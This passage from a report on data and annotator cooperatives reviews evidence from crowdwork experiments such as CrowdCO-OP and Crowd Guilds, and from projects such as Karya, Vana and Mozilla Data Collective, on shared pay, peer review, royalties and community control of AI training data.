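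All but four EU countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, and about half of the other 24 countries were debating them, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, judging by the keywords of a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Until the other countries adopt laws, annotators there generally won't be able to enforce the new rights against a private platform.

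### An experiment with shared pay

No published experiment seems to test cooperative ownership on preference comparisons. The closest evidence comes from crowd workers who shared their pay or reviewed each other on tasks with right answers.

Fan, Gadiraju and Checco (2020), in *CrowdCO-OP*, designed a scheme in which the rewards for all finished tasks go into a pool. Each worker then receives

pay = R × t / T

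where R is the total in the pool, t is the time she spent on tasks and T is the time everyone spent. All members therefore earn the same hourly wage and share the risk of badly paid tasks. That risk was real in their experiment. From the average completion times, workers on ordinary piece rates earned about $4.10 an hour for transcribing distorted characters and about $7.60 for matching product listings.

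The formula also pays people for idle time. Suppose 50 people each work for an hour and earn $250 between them, so everyone gets $5. If one of them leaves a task open for another hour and does nothing, her pay rises to $9.80, and everyone else's falls to $4.90. If she spends that hour completing another $5 of work, she gets $10, only 20 cents more than for doing nothing.

Fan and colleagues recruited 250 American workers on Mechanical Turk in the spring of 2019, 50 for each of five conditions. The workers could choose from up to 152 batches of tasks over 20 days. Only some of the conditions let them see what each batch paid and how many were available.

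| Condition | Batches completed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rates, rewards shown | 3,688 | 82.8% |
| Piece rates, rewards hidden | 1,844 | 82.9% |
| Shared pay, rewards shown | 3,456 | 86.8% |
| Shared pay, rewards hidden | 1,519 | 85.1% |
| Shared pay, rewards hidden, colleagues' hourly pay shown | 2,577 | 82.0% |

Sharing pay had no clear effect on how much work people did or on their overall accuracy. Showing people the rewards made them do far more work, whether or not they shared their pay.

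The results for individual tasks are more favourable to shared pay. Among workers who could see the rewards, those who shared pay were more accurate than those on piece rates at three of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in finding people's middle names online, where workers who shared pay got 87% right, compared with 76% under piece rates, and took about 19% longer. They did no better at transcribing characters, where extra time probably doesn't help much. Answers submitted in under a second made up 0.7% of their work, compared with 3.9% under piece rates.

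The shared scheme also paid people for their time, which may explain the gain in accuracy without any effect from cooperation. Mao and colleagues found a similar advantage when they paid individuals by the minute. Fan and colleagues would have needed another group whose members earned an hourly wage without sharing anything to separate the two effects.

They found no free-riders, which they defined as people who were both slow and inaccurate. A few unusually slow workers completed 0.4% of the batches and had little effect on anyone else's pay. This is encouraging, but a six-minute limit on each task restricted how much anyone could gain by stalling. The sums were also small, and people had only just learned how the scheme worked. Someone who did this work for a living would have more time to discover what they could gain by stalling.

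The experiment also didn't assign workers to conditions at random. Fan and colleagues advertised each condition separately, and workers could decide whether to join after reading how they would be paid. In the shared-pay group with visible rewards, 64% of workers had used Mechanical Turk for less than six months, compared with 36% of the matching piece-rate group. The researchers found almost no correlation between workers' characteristics and their performance, but people who like the idea of sharing may differ from others in ways that a short questionnaire doesn't measure.

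Fan and colleagues did not report whether people earned more under one scheme than another. They approved all the work, so nobody faced the unfair rejections that the pool was meant to insure against. Sharing may have made people more willing to return, though. During the last ten days, 37 of the 100 people in the first two shared-pay groups in the table came back to do more work, compared with 8 of the 100 on piece rates.

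In a survey afterwards, 74 of the workers rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they were fairly comfortable with sharing risks and rewards with strangers, but less sure that slower colleagues should get the same pay. Support for equal pay was highest among people on ordinary piece rates, at 3.6, and lowest among people who had shared pay with the rewards visible, at 3.05. Each group had fewer than 20 answers, so the difference could be chance, but experience of sharing doesn't seem to have made people more willing to give slower colleagues the same pay.

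### Members who review each other

A randomised experiment gives better evidence on whether workers can check each other. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) assigned 300 Mechanical Turk workers to a guild or a control group for two weeks. Guild members decided each other's standing, but the guild was not a cooperative because they owned neither the platform nor the data.

Everyone in the guild began at level 1. The system picked a sample of each member's work, removed her name and paid a member one level above her to rate it on a four-point scale. After ten reviews, her average determined whether she moved up, moved down or stayed at the same level. Higher levels were meant to bring better-paid work. Under the researchers' design, 10% of workers' earnings would fund reviews of one task in ten. Members also reviewed the reviews, so that someone would notice if senior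 members marked people unfairly.

Workers in the control group also reviewed each other's work, but the reviews affected nobody's level, and the people reviewed never saw them. They were more generous reviewers, giving an average of 3.0 out of 4 compared with 2.5 in the guild. The correlation between workers' average review score and their accuracy on tasks with known answers was 0.36 in the guild and 0.18 in the control group. Only the guild's correlation was statistically significant, but with groups of this size, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

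The reviews were still more informative than Mechanical Turk's approval ratings, which did not predict accuracy, so they could help a buyer choose annotators. But better reputations didn't clearly lead to better work. Guild members were about three points more accurate after allowing for their reviews and other factors (p = 0.07). At the end of the two weeks, 151 members were still at level 1 and only two had reached level 4, so the period may also have been too short for people to respond to the prospect of promotion.

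Some members distrusted the system. One complained that reviewers were too harsh because they wanted to show that they deserved their own level. Whiting and colleagues found that members gave each other more practical advice and less sympathy than the control group did. The researchers also warn that a guild's senior members could become an oligarchy.

The guild's method of promotion would be risky for preference comparisons because senior members set the standard for each level by deciding whom to let in. If they all preferred longer answers, they might promote people who agreed and hold back careful members who didn't. The guild would then look more skilled as its members' preferences narrowed.

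The guild could also refuse badly paid work. If more than 3% of the workers at one level rejected a task, the platform removed it for the whole guild, so at a level with 200 members, seven rejections were enough. A rule like this gives workers bargaining power, but it also lets a small minority limit what feedback the guild supplies. Whiting and colleagues chose the 3% threshold arbitrarily and didn't measure its effect on pay.

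Joining a team may make volunteers do more. *Towards crowdsourcing and cooperation in linguistic resources* (2014) describes OpenCorpora, a project in which volunteers label Russian words, either alone or in teams that compete with each other. The largest team had 170 members and came second in the ranking by number of examples. The project's researchers took this as evidence that cooperation motivates people, but volunteers chose whether to join a team, and the keenest may have been the most likely to join. The team's size also gave it an advantage in a ranking based on total output.

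### Offering workers a stake in the model

Workers who care about future earnings might accept part-ownership of a model in place of some of their pay. In *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence*, Sriraman, Bragg and Kulkarni (2017) proposed that a developer pay less for the training data at first and that the workers collect royalties from the finished model. The proposal seems never to have been tested. Its only evidence is a survey in which Mechanical Turk workers said they would give up 25% of their earnings for a stake in a model's future performance.

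The survey had just 31 respondents, according to Co-op News. Nearly half said they would give up some of their immediate pay for a 50% chance of getting back twice as much. That gamble breaks even on average, so it is surprising that so many people on low pay would take it. They may have liked the idea of owning part of a model, or answered casually because no money was at stake. Sriraman and colleagues also left open how to find customers for the model, pay for its training and divide the proceeds fairly.

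Karya has paid royalties to the people who contribute to its datasets. Whenever it resells a dataset, it gives all the proceeds to that dataset's contributors, in proportion to their hours. When TIME's reporter visited in 2023, villagers in southern India were earning at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, by reading sentences aloud in Kannada for an AI speech model. They could also get a 50% bonus once Karya confirmed that their recordings were accurate.

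By then Karya had paid nearly $800,000 in wages to about 30,000 people, or roughly $27 each, and $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 people, or $29 each, which is about six hours' pay. None of the workers TIME met had received royalties yet. Karya also limits each person's total earnings to $1,500 so that others get a turn, but nobody had reached the limit. A limit like that would bring a wider range of people into a feedback project, but it would also remove annotators once they had gained experience.

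The evidence on the quality of Karya's data comes from one person, Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher and unpaid member of Karya's oversight board. She told TIME that the error rate was typically below 1%, which she said almost never happened with other data, and she credited the relatively high wages. Even if she is right, the case doesn't show that ownership improved the recordings, because Karya's workers differ from other suppliers' in their wages, accuracy bonus and recruitment through charities, as well as their royalties. Royalties also depend on hours, so a careful reader earns no more from them than a careless one whose recordings are just good enough to sell.

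Karya is also not a cooperative in the sense used here. An American non-profit controls its two Indian entities, and TIME does not mention workers having a vote. Karya had refused four offers of work that would have exposed workers to traumatic material, but that is considerate management rather than collective control.

Vana is closer to collective ownership, at least in principle. People export their data from services such as Reddit, put it in encrypted digital wallets and decide whether to contribute it to a proposed AI model. If they do, they own part of the model and earn money when someone uses it, in proportion to how much their data helped. According to Winn's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, more than 140,000 people contributed Reddit data to one such model and decided how others could use it.

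The number of contributors shows that many people will pool data they already have. It is weak evidence that they would give careful feedback, because exporting old posts takes a few minutes, while judging answers carefully takes that long for every comparison. Winn's article relies on one of Vana's founders and was written for MIT, where Vana began as a class project. It doesn't report what contributors earned, how many voted or whether their data was better than data from elsewhere, so it is best read as Vana's description of itself.

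### Letting software coordinate who shares what

Members of a cooperative could agree on how much data a buyer needs and divide the work of supplying it. Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Privacy Recovery*, explored this idea with phone data at ETH Zurich. They recruited 123 people, mostly students, and 89 took part in every stage. Participants first made 64 unpaid decisions about how much data from four phone sensors to share with different kinds of organisations for different purposes. Over the next two days they faced the same decisions for money, with higher rewards for data they considered more private.

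Payment made people share much more data. Their privacy scores, which fall as they share more, dropped by about 45% on both days. The researchers then used software to simulate coordination. For each participant, it selected one of the three sets of decisions she had already made (one unpaid and two paid), so that the group's combined data came as close as possible to a target.

| Target | Mismatch with unpaid choices | Mismatch with paid choices | Mismatch after coordination |
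|---|---|---|---|
| Very high privacy | 30.1% | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Very low privacy | 12.1% | 15.2% | 6.2% |

Coordination also cut the average cost of the data by 10.7% compared with the paid days, from about 933 Swiss francs to 833. Some improvement was almost inevitable, since software that can mix people's choices should find a better match than any one set of choices provides. The benefits of coordination were calculated, and nobody in the experiment had to accept the software's decisions or vote on the target. The rise in sharing is a before-and-after result, and practice may have contributed to it because everyone made the unpaid choices first.

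The experiment also suggests that trust matters less when people are seeking rewards. In the researchers' models of privacy, the organisation receiving the data accounted for 41% of the importance people gave to the three factors, and the type of data accounted for 25%. In choices that increased people's rewards, the organisation's share fell to 25% and the data type's share rose to 45%. If feedback works the same way, a trusted cooperative might do more to attract volunteers than to attract paid annotators.

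A cooperative could use similar software to make its feedback more representative, for instance by asking members from under-represented groups to judge more comparisons. Phone sensors collect data automatically, but each extra judgment would take those members time and could be careless.

### Communities that set their own terms

Some groups care more about controlling how others use their data than about being paid for it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has collected recordings from over half a million volunteers for Common Voice, a public speech dataset. As AI companies grew, some contributing communities began to ask who was benefiting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026). Others still wanted their data open to everyone.

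Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, lets each community make its dataset free, restrict it to research or certain countries, or charge for it. The collective passes on the whole price and charges the downloader a separate fee. By June 2026 it had hundreds of datasets in more than 300 languages, but its payment system was not yet ready. It is a British social enterprise with $10 million from the Mozilla Foundation, and its founder says its purpose is locked into its governance. Communities control their own datasets, which is different from owning the organisation or electing its leaders.

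These details come from an email interview with the founder. They show that communities will share data on such terms, but they don't show whether people contributed more or took more care than they would have for an open dataset. Common Voice had already attracted its volunteers without payment or restrictive licences.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is another example of community control. It collected speech from Māori speakers to build language technology, and it lets others use the data only in ways it believes will benefit Māori people. This is one case, and the community has strong ties and a shared interest in its language. Annotators who have never met and work on different subjects may find it much harder to agree on what benefits them.

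*How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) argues that small cooperatives tied to particular communities are more promising than one large one. It also argues that communities have good reason to decide together, because data about one person often reveals something about others. The paper supports its case with accounts by the projects' own founders and leaders. These accounts help explain how the projects work, but the people who wrote them have an incentive to present their projects well, and failed projects are less likely to have anyone left to write about them.

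### How cooperatives stay in business

A cooperative has to survive long enough for its members to benefit from controlling it. Fink found little information on whether data cooperatives can support themselves. Some charge membership fees, some depend on foundations or companies, and others hope to sell access to their data. MIDATA, a health data cooperative, lets members choose which research projects may use their records and aims to earn money from researchers. But buyers want large datasets, which are difficult to build without giving people a good reason to join. Commercial rivals can also spend far more on attracting people.

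Karya had the same weakness in 2023. Its customers paid market rates for data, but grants covered the salaries of all 24 full-time employees. TIME's reporter concluded that the model could collapse if the grants ended. Chopra said Karya had plenty of people who wanted to work but not enough customers. A cooperative that offers better conditions may therefore still have little work to share out.

An annotators' cooperative that only negotiated contracts and reviewed members' work would need less money than a health data cooperative, but it would need much more if it wanted to stop buyers from copying its data. Fink describes a system developed at MIT in which buyers send their algorithms to the cooperative and get back only the results. To train a reward model this way, the cooperative would have to run the training itself or pay for a secure place to do it. A developer could still keep the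 finished model after a member withdrew her judgments.

If a cooperative closes, its members could lose control of their data as well as their income. Fink considers it an open question whether the data would then be secure. Members could require in advance that the cooperative delete all the data or transfer it to an organisation they approve, but this wouldn't recover copies that buyers already have.
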